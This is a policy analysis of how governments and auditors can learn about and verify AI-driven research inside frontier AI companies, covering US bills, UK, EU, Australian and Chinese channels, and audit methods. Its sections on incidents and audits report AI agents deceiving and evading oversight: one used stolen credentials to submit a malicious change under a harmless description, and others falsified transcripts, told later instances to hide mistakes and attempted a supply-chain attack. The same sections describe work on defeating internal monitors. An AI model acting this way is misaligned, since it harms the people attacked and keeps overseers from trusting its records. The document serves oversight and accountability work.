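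General federal law already makes it a crime to knowingly deceive the government about something material, and this would apply to the summaries. But prosecutors would have to prove the crime beyond reasonable doubt, while a civil penalty requires less proof. Congress could make civil penalties available for lies in the summaries by extending the bill's ban to every filing.

The bill would give its strongest power to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it after making a new finding. Companies could ask for a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence for the order. Anyone who violated an order could be penalized up to $10 million a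 day, and wilful violators could go to prison.

This power covers internal research, but acceleration alone probably would not justify using it. The bill defines catastrophe much as California does, by the deaths, injuries or damage from a single incident. The model also has to contribute in one of a few ways, such as helping someone build a weapon or escaping its developer's control. If a company reported that AI now led 90% of its research and that progress had become five times faster, the Secretary could not stop it on those grounds alone. The Secretary would need evidence that a foreseeable and material risk of such an incident was present or impending.

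The bill would also make this the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That would protect companies from improvised orders. It would also make the narrow definition more important, because a government that wanted to slow automated research before it foresaw a specific catastrophe would need another law.

### Timing and prospects

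The information would take a long time to arrive even if Congress passed the bill quickly. If it became law on 1 March 2027, the Under Secretary would have 180 days, until 28 August, to create a channel for the quarterly summaries, so the first might arrive in late November. Companies would not need a safety framework until March 2028. If the first verifier received its licence as soon as the licensing rules were due, very large developers would have until late August 2028 to hire a verifier.

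A company would not need to have a verifier until about 18 months after the bill became law. According to a tracker cited by R&D World (2026), the median gap between a leading company's frontier releases is 49 days so far in 2026, compared with about 170 in 2023. At the 2026 pace, a company would release about 11 models in those 18 months.

A new office would have to do most of this work. According to *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, the Under Secretary would receive the frameworks, audits and verifiers' reports, and would have to issue all the required regulations within the same 180 days. The bill provides for fees to cover registration costs but sets aside no money for the rest of the office's work.

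As introduced, the bill could also have stopped state reporting before federal reporting began. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reports, with no delayed start for the ban. The word "new" leaves some doubt about existing laws, but the July *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office names SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as the kind of laws the clause targets. Given the dates above, California might have gone about nine months without internal-use summaries before the federal government received its first.

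Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised version under which more protective state laws would survive. By 29 November she had not released the full text.

The bill is unlikely to become law in its July form. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page listed it in September as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. If it has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

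Democrats will control both chambers of Congress, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it is still unclear what the party will do about AI. With around 259 of 435 House seats, Democrats would need Republican votes to override a presidential veto. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports interest from both parties in rules for frontier models, but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain.

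### Narrower bills and voluntary commitments

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down the most powerful AI systems, and would give companies 15 days to report incidents. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers only systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing. The Hugging Face breach, which had become public two days earlier, began during a test of a model OpenAI had not released. The bill might therefore not apply to the kind of incident that gave it momentum, and it would not cover research models kept inside a company.

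The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, introduced in March, would have the Federal Trade Commission decide what developers of the largest models must publish about how they train and test them, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* (2026). Such rules could reveal some of what AI contributed to a model's training, for example if they required companies to disclose how much of the data came from other models. They might not cover how AI helped with the experiments used to develop the model.

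The executive branch has relied mainly on cooperation. Under President Trump's order of June 2026, companies can voluntarily give the government access to a model up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. R&D World reports that whether the order covers a model depends on its hacking ability, as measured by a classified test. The order therefore gives the government little information about a model that speeds up research but is used only inside the company.

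On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord commits the companies to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press and Forbes reported that month. These measures could improve how companies check their own work, but the accord is not legally binding.

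Securities law has probably come closest to requiring companies to make a statement about automated research. Companies that offer shares to the public must disclose material risks in their filings, and Anthropic's warning about dramatic acceleration appeared in one. Investors can sue over misleading filings, which gives companies a strong reason to be careful. But the disclosure covers only what matters to investors, and it need not include a figure that officials could track from quarter to quarter.

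### OpenAI's blueprint and the order of steps

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published on 2 June, is the only framework discussed here that directly addresses automated research, and OpenAI would itself have to comply with it. In it, OpenAI calls recursive self-improvement potentially the most consequential safety issue of the coming decade and acknowledges that policymakers have no reliable way to measure it.

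OpenAI wants companies to assess their progress towards self-improvement and publish how they track it. CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI centre, would develop methods and indicators together with companies, academics and other governments. Companies would share "appropriate" measurements with CAISI, and certified outside assessors would check them periodically. CAISI would then advise policymakers on whether more safeguards were needed. OpenAI also wants these assessments to cover highly capable models that companies use internally.

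This is a good outline, but important parts are vague. OpenAI does not explain who decides which measurements are appropriate. It uses "self-improvement" in the loose sense, which already fits every frontier developer. It also proposes a duty to report incidents but mentions only deployed models, so the duty might not cover a breach like the one at Hugging Face.

Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique for the Institute for Security and Technology that shares the blueprint's title, focuses on the order of the steps. OpenAI wants a federal law to replace state laws on the same risks. Congress could do that in a single vote, but the measurements, trained assessors and a well-staffed CAISI would take years to build. If Congress replaces the state laws first, they would disappear before the federal system works. As an example of how long definitions can take, Khan cites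 a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks. Four years later, the government still hadn't settled on a definition of a reportable incident.

Khan also worries about who writes the benchmark for self-improvement. The companies have most of the expertise and would supply the data, so they could shape the benchmark even if CAISI published it under its own name. A neutral law would then rest on the industry's idea of what counts as dangerous. Khan proposes that CAISI publish its methods, have independent researchers validate them and keep the final decision on the text. She adds that because there are only about five frontier developers, government staff might be able to do the assessments faster and more independently than a new private industry could.

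Khan's warning about the order of steps is convincing, and Trahan's later move to preserve stronger state laws would remove much of the danger from the FRONTIER Act. But Khan's claim that nobody can be required to monitor self-improvement until the field can define it goes too far if it applies to every useful figure. Companies can already count the chip-hours their agents use and the AI-written changes that nobody reads. Congress could require companies to report a few such counts immediately, let CAISI work on harder measures such as acceleration, and consider replacing state laws only once the federal reports were arriving.

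CAISI would need stability to do this work. Transformer reported in July that CAISI's head, Chris Fall, had resigned after three months. Khan expects salaries for scarce experts to be a bigger constraint than computing power, because CAISI would have to compete with the companies for them.

### Figures that no current duty would produce

Current law would require at most part of one of the ten lines in Northmere's quarterly filing. It requires attempts by AI to subvert research to be reported if they are serious enough to count as critical safety incidents. The notes in which GPT-5.6 Sol told later instances to hide mistakes might not meet that standard, and a count of only the worst cases would do little to show whether such behaviour was becoming more common.

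No current duty would produce:

- the share of research that AI leads, or the share of computing power that research agents use
- the amount of AI-written research code, how much of it people read and how many serious defects it contains
- how often AI's recommendations decide matters such as launching a training run
- how far a company's best internal model is ahead of its best public one
- an estimate of how much AI has sped up progress, with its uncertainty
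- notice that a company has given its agents more freedom to act without approval

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would not produce these either, unless officials used their power to demand additional information from the largest companies. Congress could get them more reliably through a short amendment requiring each quarterly summary to include figures on automated research from a list that the Under Secretary sets and updates. The amendment could also extend the ban on false statements to these summaries and let officials lower the coverage thresholds as well as raise them. California could add similar figures to the summaries it already receives, though it would need an office with the expertise to interpret them.

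The table compares the instruments as of December 2026.

| Instrument and status | Covers internal use? | Asks about automated research? | Who receives information, and how often | If a report is false or missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 executive order and 2024 Commerce proposal; order revoked January 2025, rule not final by then | Yes, from training onwards | No | Federal government; quarterly under the proposal | No duty remains |
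| California SB 53; in force | Yes, through the framework and risk summaries | No | Emergency Services office, every three months or on another reasonable schedule; public sees the framework | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act; takes effect January 2027 | Not among the common duties CSIS lists | No | Public sees the framework; state receives incident reports within 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
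| Illinois SB 315; approved 2026 | Not among the common duties CSIS lists | No | Public sees the framework | Compulsory outside assessment may reveal it |
| FRONTIER Act; pending, under revision | Yes | No, but officials could ask the largest companies | Commerce Department, every three months; verifiers' reports at least every six | Up to $1 million a day if missing; no specific ban on false quarterly summaries |
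| AI Kill Switch Act; pending | No, only systems offered to others | No | Homeland Security, within 15 days of an incident | Up to $2 million a day |
| AI Foundation Model Transparency Act; introduced March 2026 | Its focus is how companies train and test models | Not directly | Public; the Federal Trade Commission would set the details | Depends on the final law and rules |
| June 2026 order; voluntary | Only models headed for release | No | Federal government, up to 30 days before release to partners | No penalty for staying out |
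| White House Accord; voluntary | No enforceable duty | No enforceable duty | No enforceable duty | No legal penalty |
| OpenAI's blueprint; a proposal | Yes, through periodic assessments | Yes | CAISI, periodically; public sees how companies track progress | "Enforceable consequences", not specified |

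## What governments outside the United States can find out

If Congress required companies to report figures like Northmere's, the reports would go to American officials. Britain, Australia and most other countries would have no right to see them, although a dangerous model built in California could harm their citizens too. These governments depend on what companies publish, what their own tests of models show, what they can legally require from companies that do business in their countries, and what the US government shares with them.

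All governments get access to a published figure at the same time. According to Mowshowitz in *AI #197*, OpenAI has shared how the perplexity of its base models has changed over time and suggested using it to follow progress. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. A base model has finished its main training run but none of the later stages. Any government could use these figures to see whether OpenAI's models were improving faster, but not whether AI was the reason or how well people were checking the work.

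### British access by agreement

Britain relies mainly on testing. Its AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, has about eight times the annual budget of its American counterpart, which gets roughly $10 million, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. The Indian Express reports that major developers give the institute access to models before release under voluntary agreements. Companies can therefore end this access whenever they like, and a foreign government with influence over them can get them to end it.

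In September 2026, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'*. The British government replied that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra the week before, ahead of its public release. The institute then published a letter saying Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. There were also reports that month that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete.

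On 12 October, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not list them all, so it was unclear from the announcement whether they included Mythos 5.1. He was confident that testing would continue, but added that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

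Access may also limit a government's political choices. More than 20 countries, including Germany, Canada and Ireland, support an initiative led by Norway and Finland to draw up global rules for AI. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, did not sign up to it at the United Nations in September. In LBC's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*, the former cabinet minister Darren Jones suggests that the government wants to stay close to Washington partly because of Britain's special access to American models. That is a critic's explanation, but a government that can lose its main source of information overnight has a reason to avoid offending whoever controls it.

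### What testing can and cannot reveal

Access to a model gives the institute good evidence of what the model can do. On 1 December, the institute announced that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had completed its hardest simulated cyberattack, on the network of a fictional company with sensitive research. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* reports that the test took five months to build and that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in just over five hours without help. Both models did original security research on their own, which the institute had not seen before. The simulated network had no human defenders, and the testers had removed the usual safeguards against misuse, so the result doesn't show how an attack on a well-defended company would go.

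A similar test could show that a model can do AI research but, like a public benchmark, wouldn't show how the company uses it. Pre-release testing also comes too late to track internal use. If a company uses a model internally for five months before release and gives the institute access for the last three weeks, the institute first sees the model more than four months after the company's researchers started working with it. If the company never releases the model, a pre-release test may never happen.

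Some of the AI Security Institute's work gets closer to the research process. *Updates on AISI's work* lists a July project in which staff tried to defeat frontier companies' internal monitors, much like the staged sabotage that Chan and colleagues propose. In April, the institute published tests of whether models would sabotage AI safety research. A government can learn something about oversight without legal powers, as long as companies cooperate. To learn about automated research, Britain should ask for access to a model when a company starts using it internally, and for figures on that use.

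Governments that test powerful models also need a safe place to do it. During a routine cyber evaluation at the institute, AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The institute disclosed the incident, investigated why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack (one that reaches its victims through software they rely on) and changed its security. A smaller country that wants its own testing programme would have to pay for similar precautions or use Britain's expertise, which Burnham has offered to share.

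### The institute's letter to the prime minister

The institute's directors described the danger from automated research in the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). The four-page letter is dated 29 November, and Burnham's office published it the next day.

According to Inc. Russia, de Zoete and Burnikell drew on three years of research into frontier models and on data from OpenAI, Anthropic and independent research organisations. They cited company figures including Anthropic's 26% for research led by Claude and OpenAI's count of agent-workdays. They warned that automation could considerably speed up AI progress as early as 2027.

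Their concern also applies to partial automation, which could force companies to leave some of the checking to other AI systems. De Zoete and Burnikell also wrote that existing safety techniques have significant limitations and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems. HeadTopics' *KI-Watchdog warnt vor selbstentwickelnden Nachfolgern* adds that they know of no method that ensures models always act as their developers intend.

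*Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, in The Straits Times, quotes the directors' central conclusion: they "believe, though remain highly uncertain" that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. The directors said they don't know when or by how much progress will speed up. Shortages of chips and training data could slow it, as could AI's difficulty in interpreting ambiguous results. They also said that many of their figures come from the developers' own assessments.

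Anthropic and OpenAI had already published most of the automation figures reported from the letter, so even a well-funded institute with years of special access had few better numbers to give its prime minister. The institute's own measurements mostly concern capabilities. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete alone had been doubling every eight months, and by February was doubling in under five. That is a rise from a little under threefold growth a year to more than fivefold. But the conclusion compares the growth of capabilities with the growth of oversight, and nobody has comparable measurements of oversight over time. The directors' uncertainty and their request for more transparency therefore seem justified.

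Burnham used stronger language, telling a parliamentary committee that the world was approaching a dangerous "tipping point". Politicians who want other countries to act have reasons to speak this way, but officials who use the letter as evidence should rely on the directors' wording.

### Voluntary standards and the Manchester Compact

Inc. Russia reported that the institute planned to publish draft voluntary standards within weeks, covering risk management, the monitoring of frontier models and transparency about automated research. The British prime minister's office wants them ready for discussion before the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, meets in Miami. In preparation, the institute published a post in October on the technical practices that frontier developers most urgently need.

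Voluntary standards could be useful because writing the common definitions that are still missing takes expertise rather than legal power. If the institute defined AI-led work well, perhaps starting from the list of useful evidence in its November primer, and Anthropic and OpenAI both adopted the definition, every government could compare their published figures. However, a company can drop a voluntary measure as soon as the results are embarrassing.

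British politicians have considered imposing legal requirements on AI companies. Ritchie points out in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that the governing Labour party promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. In September 2026, the chair of the House of Commons science committee asked whether voluntary commitments were still enough, and LBC reported that officials had threatened companies with legislation unless they gave Britain full visibility of new models.

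Stuart Harvey, the head of the data company Datactics, told ITPro that Britain should consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country. He also wants to see exactly what data goes into companies' models. Britain has some leverage, since Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and the other leading developers have British customers. But a company can leave if a rule asks too much of it. A company that earned 4% of its revenue in Britain (an invented figure) would probably fill in a short confidential form to keep that revenue, but it might well leave rather than hand over its training data.

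Burnham's larger plan is a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which he hopes the G20 will agree to under Britain's presidency. Its principles include openness from developers about risks, fast incident reports and independent checks. According to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*, the leaders' summit is on 27 and 28 November 2027, almost a year after the institute's letter came out. At this year's pace, a leading company would release about seven models in that time. Burnham has acknowledged that the world can't wait for the summit.

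The United States may not agree even then. President Trump told the United Nations in September that his country "totally rejects" any attempt to create what he called a globalist scheme of control for AI. The G20 works by consensus, so a compact that binds companies is unlikely while he holds that view. Common definitions and a promise to tell other governments about incidents would be easier for the United States to accept, because they don't limit what companies may build. Countries without leading developers could also set the same reporting conditions for their markets. A company might leave Britain to avoid these conditions, but would be much less likely to leave Britain, Germany and Canada together.

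### The European Union's legal powers

The European Union already has such conditions in its AI Act of 2024, which applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it trained the model. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual American threshold. Companies with such models must assess and reduce these risks and report serious incidents.

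Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can demand a company's technical documentation and any further information it needs to check compliance. If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 allows the Commission to evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that can include source code. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies that refuse or give incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under a voluntary agreement, a company could refuse without penalty.

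The main gap in the EU AI Act is internal deployment. The Act's duties depend on a company placing a model on the EU market, and it exempts research, testing and development before that point. Its introductory text also excludes a company's own model if the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A lawyer could argue that a model that builds the company's next product is essential to that product. But a model that stays on servers in California and never reaches European customers is probably outside the Commission's powers.

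The Commission can still learn about internal research indirectly, once that research leads to a model for the European market. The required documentation covers the training process and the main design choices, so the Commission could ask which of these choices AI agents had made and who had checked them. It would find it harder to justify asking how much faster the whole company's research had become, because its questions must help it assess compliance with the Act.

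A code of practice from July 2025 explains how companies can meet these duties. It lists loss of control as a systemic risk and a model's ability to automate AI research as something companies should consider. Companies that sign the code promise to assess risks during development too, and to give the Commission's AI Office a report on the model by the time they release it. They also agree to send a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model within five days of becoming aware of it. The code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign it must still comply with the Act.

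The Act does not oblige the Commission to announce its requests for information, and it protects trade secrets in the answers. The Commission may therefore have asked about automated research without the public knowing. If it published a yearly count of its requests by subject, the European Parliament could see whether the Commission was using its powers, and no company's answers would be exposed.

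### Late notice in Australia

Australia's experience in 2026 shows why a government should not depend on a company to decide when it learns of an incident. In an incident that involved OpenAI and Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, the access took place in June. OpenAI knew about it in August, and the Australian government learned of it in September, at least two months after the access and possibly almost four. Until they knew, officials could not look for damage, close the route or warn other agencies.

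As with Northmere's notice, a shorter reporting deadline would have solved only part of the problem, because OpenAI did not find out about the access until at least a month after it happened.

The duty to report also has to include notifying the affected country. A report to American officials within 72 hours would help Australia only if those officials passed it on. Burnham's government plans to require organisations that provide essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours, which would give Britain a source of information independent of AI companies. However, a hospital or ministry can report only the attacks it notices. It would see no sign of automated research inside a foreign company, so an outside government could remain unaware of a rapid acceleration in that research for even longer than Australia was unaware of the access to Medicare.

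### What an incident channel with China would reveal

Foreign governments can test some Chinese models more easily than American ones, because several leading Chinese developers let anyone download theirs. Britain's institute can therefore test them without permission from Beijing or the company. It found that the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. The gap may have narrowed because AI was doing more of the research in China, or because Chinese companies had copied methods or trained on the outputs of American models. Testing the finished model can't distinguish these causes, and it doesn't cover models that Chinese companies keep for themselves.

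The United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on advanced AI on 25 September 2026, as Axios and Reuters reported that month. The next exchange was due by November. The channel is worth having because it could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If a Chinese company's AI agents broke into an American network, Beijing could use it to explain that it had not ordered an attack.

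Such a message might incidentally reveal something about automated research. For example, if Beijing reported that the agents had escaped while running training experiments, Washington would learn that the company gave them this work and how much freedom they had. But Beijing could leave that out, and Washington would have no way to check what it was told. If no message came, there might have been no incidents, the company might have missed them, or Beijing might have withheld them.

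An incident channel would not carry routine figures such as the share of research done by AI, the computing power that agents use or how far internal models are ahead of public ones. The two governments could agree in their dialogue to exchange a few of these figures, though each would want a way to check the other's. Without such an agreement, research at a Chinese company could become five times faster without causing an accident, and Beijing would have no incident to report.

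## How to check that the reports are true

A company can file a misleading report without anyone lying. METR found in its review that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no" when summarising a staff survey for the February 2026 risk report. In August, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in an automatic filter against chemical and biological misuse. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), the company had not noticed the gap earlier, and the discovery changed a past risk rating. Outside checks therefore have to catch honest mistakes and vague terms as well as deception.

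### How figures go wrong

A figure can change because the company has changed what the figure covers. For example, adding unreleased models raised the estimate of Anthropic's speed-up from 1.7 to 1.9 times, as Infobae explains. METR gave this reason, and without it readers would have thought research had sped up further. An official should suspect a new definition when one figure jumps but related figures do not.

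Selective disclosure is harder to notice. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI first gave outside investigators about 285 transcripts (records of an agent's reasoning and actions) from the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI had picked them by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out that the set was incomplete, OpenAI ran a broader search and supplied 1,196. METR does not accuse OpenAI of hiding anything, but the first set would have given a poor picture of what the other agents were doing. Possible signs of selective disclosure include a random sample that differs from the examples a company chose, or the disappearance of a figure that used to appear in every filing.

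A company can also move work out of the category it has to report. Suppose it relabels the agents that write training code as "software maintenance", which it doesn't have to report. Research agents' share of its computing power would appear to fall from 14% to 9%, while maintenance's share would grow by the same amount. Officials would see this only if the company had to account for all of its computing power.

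Once a figure can lead to a penalty or a halt, people have a reason to improve the figure without improving the work. Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Researchers found the higher emissions by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. At an AI company, staff required to read 60% of AI-written changes could meet the target by opening each one for a few seconds. Records of how long they spent on each change would show this. A series of quarterly figures just below the value that triggers a review would also be suspicious.

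Finally, companies use their own models to rate the records behind their figures, as Anthropic did for its automation index. This can go wrong, as METR found when it had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts. One agent in the breach had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code under a harmless description. The model's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. METR had another copy of the model review the case, and that copy replied that the first summary may have been too harsh, because the other agents had approved the change. People can check for bias by rating a random sample again and seeing whether the model's errors mostly favour the company.

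### Comparing the figures with one another

An official can start by checking whether the figures in a filing are consistent with each other. This requires only the filing and some totals that others can confirm, such as payroll records and invoices for chips and electricity. Chan and colleagues also suggest that outside groups estimate companies' headcount and computing use from public sources, which would give the official independent figures to compare with the filing.

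Aldermoor, an invented company, files these figures:

| | April to June | July to September |
|---|---|---|
| Share of research that AI led, weighted by the hours people would have needed | 30% | 31% |
| Chip-hours used by research agents | 20 million | 60 million |
| Tasks agents completed | 400,000 | 1.1 million |
| Research staff | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The agents used three times as much computing power in the summer as in the spring, yet AI's share of the work rose only from 30% to 31%. If each researcher works 500 hours a quarter, the researchers' total is 500,000 hours. AI's 30% share in the spring would then equal about 214,000 hours, at 93 chip-hours each. Its 31% share in the summer would equal about 225,000 hours, at 267 chip-hours each. If an hour of AI-led work had still taken 93 chip-hours, the agents would have done about 643,000 hours in the summer, and AI's share would have been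 56%.

A switch to a larger model or more frequent failures by the agents could innocently explain only a little of the gap, because computing power per completed task rose only from 50 to 55 chip-hours. The tasks may have become smaller, or Aldermoor may now count more of the agents' work as led by people. The official can't tell which from the filing, but knows to ask Aldermoor about both.

This kind of check can't catch a bad definition that the company applies consistently, or false figures that all agree. But such figures are hard to invent when other people hold some of the records. For example, 60 million chip-hours in a quarter requires about 27,000 chips running day and night, and whoever sold or rented those chips to the company should have a record of it.

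### Sampling the original records

To settle the question, an inspector visits Aldermoor and randomly selects 200 pieces of work from each quarter that the company had labelled as led by people, with longer pieces more likely to be chosen. Independent experts, who don't see the labels, conclude that AI led 10% of this work in the spring and 40% in the summer. The corrected AI-led share is 37% for the spring (30% plus a tenth of the other 70%) and about 59% for the summer, with a sampling error of roughly 5 points in the summer figure. This is a rise of more than 20 points, although the reported share had seemed steady. Staff explain that since July they had counted any task as led by a person if someone had approved the agent's plan.

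The inspector needs access to agent logs, code and research notes, which can stay on the company's premises. The inspector also has to sample from a list that the reporting team did not compile. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR randomly picked 100 messages that agents had sent one another and searched its transcripts for the agent that wrote each one. From this it concluded that the agents in its transcripts had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. A government inspector could similarly pick jobs from the billing records for chips and ask for the matching logs. As with comprehension audits, fewer than 100 random picks would almost certainly reveal a company that had withheld 5% of its logs.

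Sampling works less well if the logs are false. Agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts METR examined. All the cases it found were small experiments and easy to spot, but METR acknowledges that a successful enough cover-up might leave no trace in the transcript. In October, METR recommended treating the tools that record and display agents' behaviour as critical to security. Companies could also send the government a digital fingerprint of each day's logs, a short code that no longer matches if anyone edits them later. The code would not reveal anything an agent falsified as the log was being written.

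### Outside audits

An auditor goes further and asks whether the evidence supports the company's conclusions. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it could also use material from an earlier review. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, that material included five passages the public could not read, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions.

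METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low, but found that the report did not adequately support this. Anthropic's argument did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it. METR relied mainly on other evidence, including its own tests, and would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the report. Such a finding is useful because a company relying on a weak argument may not notice when its conclusion stops being true. By Anthropic's next report, METR found it plausible that the models had crossed the company's threshold.

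Auditors can also test the systems that produce the figures. METR reports that its staff twice spent three weeks in 2026 attacking the systems that monitor agents inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Both times they found several new vulnerabilities. If a company reports that it monitors 90% of agent activity, a test like this helps an official judge how much protection the monitoring provides.

An audit depends on what the company hands over and usually covers a limited period. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered one month in its assessment of the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. A company could loosen its controls the month after. Auditors like these are good at catching an honest company's mistakes but would find deliberate deception much harder to detect.

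### Six days inside OpenAI

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach is the best test so far of what outsiders can find out after something goes wrong. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI in three visits between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI had planned for two days but invited them back to see more data.

The two sides agreed on seven questions in advance, including what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI added a question about whether the design of the test had contributed to what happened. The investigators were not to assess whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the breach extended or whether the planned repairs were adequate. OpenAI also set the period they would examine, from 26 June to 13 July, although its agents had used unauthorised message boards since May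 and compromised more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. Under METR's own proposal for such investigations, which The Decoder describes, investigators would also trace the behaviour to particular training runs and assess whether the developer's fixes address the cause. METR thought this could take weeks or months.

The investigators could not question the main model behind the attack because OpenAI had deactivated it. They also had to ask OpenAI for data because they couldn't search its systems themselves. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except the general scope and terms of the work. For example, it allowed only 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, while METR's private report contained more than 100. METR stated that, apart from redactions it pointed out, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

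Three people could not read about 1,300 transcripts in six days, since many ran to millions of tokens. They had GPT-5.6 Sol read most of them, using free access worth about $400,000, and it produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. It also made serious errors, including leaving a large amount of data out of an early chart and inventing differences between two sets of transcripts. About 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of the same model, and METR could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. Investigators would be safer using a model from another developer. To avoid sending OpenAI's secrets to a rival, they could run a freely downloadable model on OpenAI's premises.

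The investigators still established a lot about how the agents behaved, and they praised OpenAI's researchers for their openness. But they acknowledged that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders had affected some of their decisions about the text, though they stand by their findings. An inspector with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about discouraging invitations.

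### Evaluators who stay

Embedded evaluators are outside assessors who work inside a company with access comparable to its own risk staff's. They can follow a project as it develops and notice things that nobody would think to put in a report. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to having them, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

The two companies then had to agree on terms with the evaluators. Amodei had said the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, which cites two people familiar with the talks, both companies were still, on 5 October, seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information but not to approve whole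 reports. The companies also feared that evaluators would pass secrets to rivals, so the parties discussed having employees watch the evaluators work.

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture (the basic design of the network). Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what was removed.

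The architecture exclusion might prevent the evaluators from seeing whether agents had discovered a better basic design, which would be important evidence of lasting acceleration. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic generally tries to share such information after an internal review when the stakes justify it. The company compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside large banks, but admits the parallel is imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners.

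Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit that is reviewing one chapter of the August risk report, needs approval to publish. Faculty, which belongs to the consulting company Accenture, may have a financial conflict of interest. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and already runs a joint business group with it. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, though the companies let it use their models for free.

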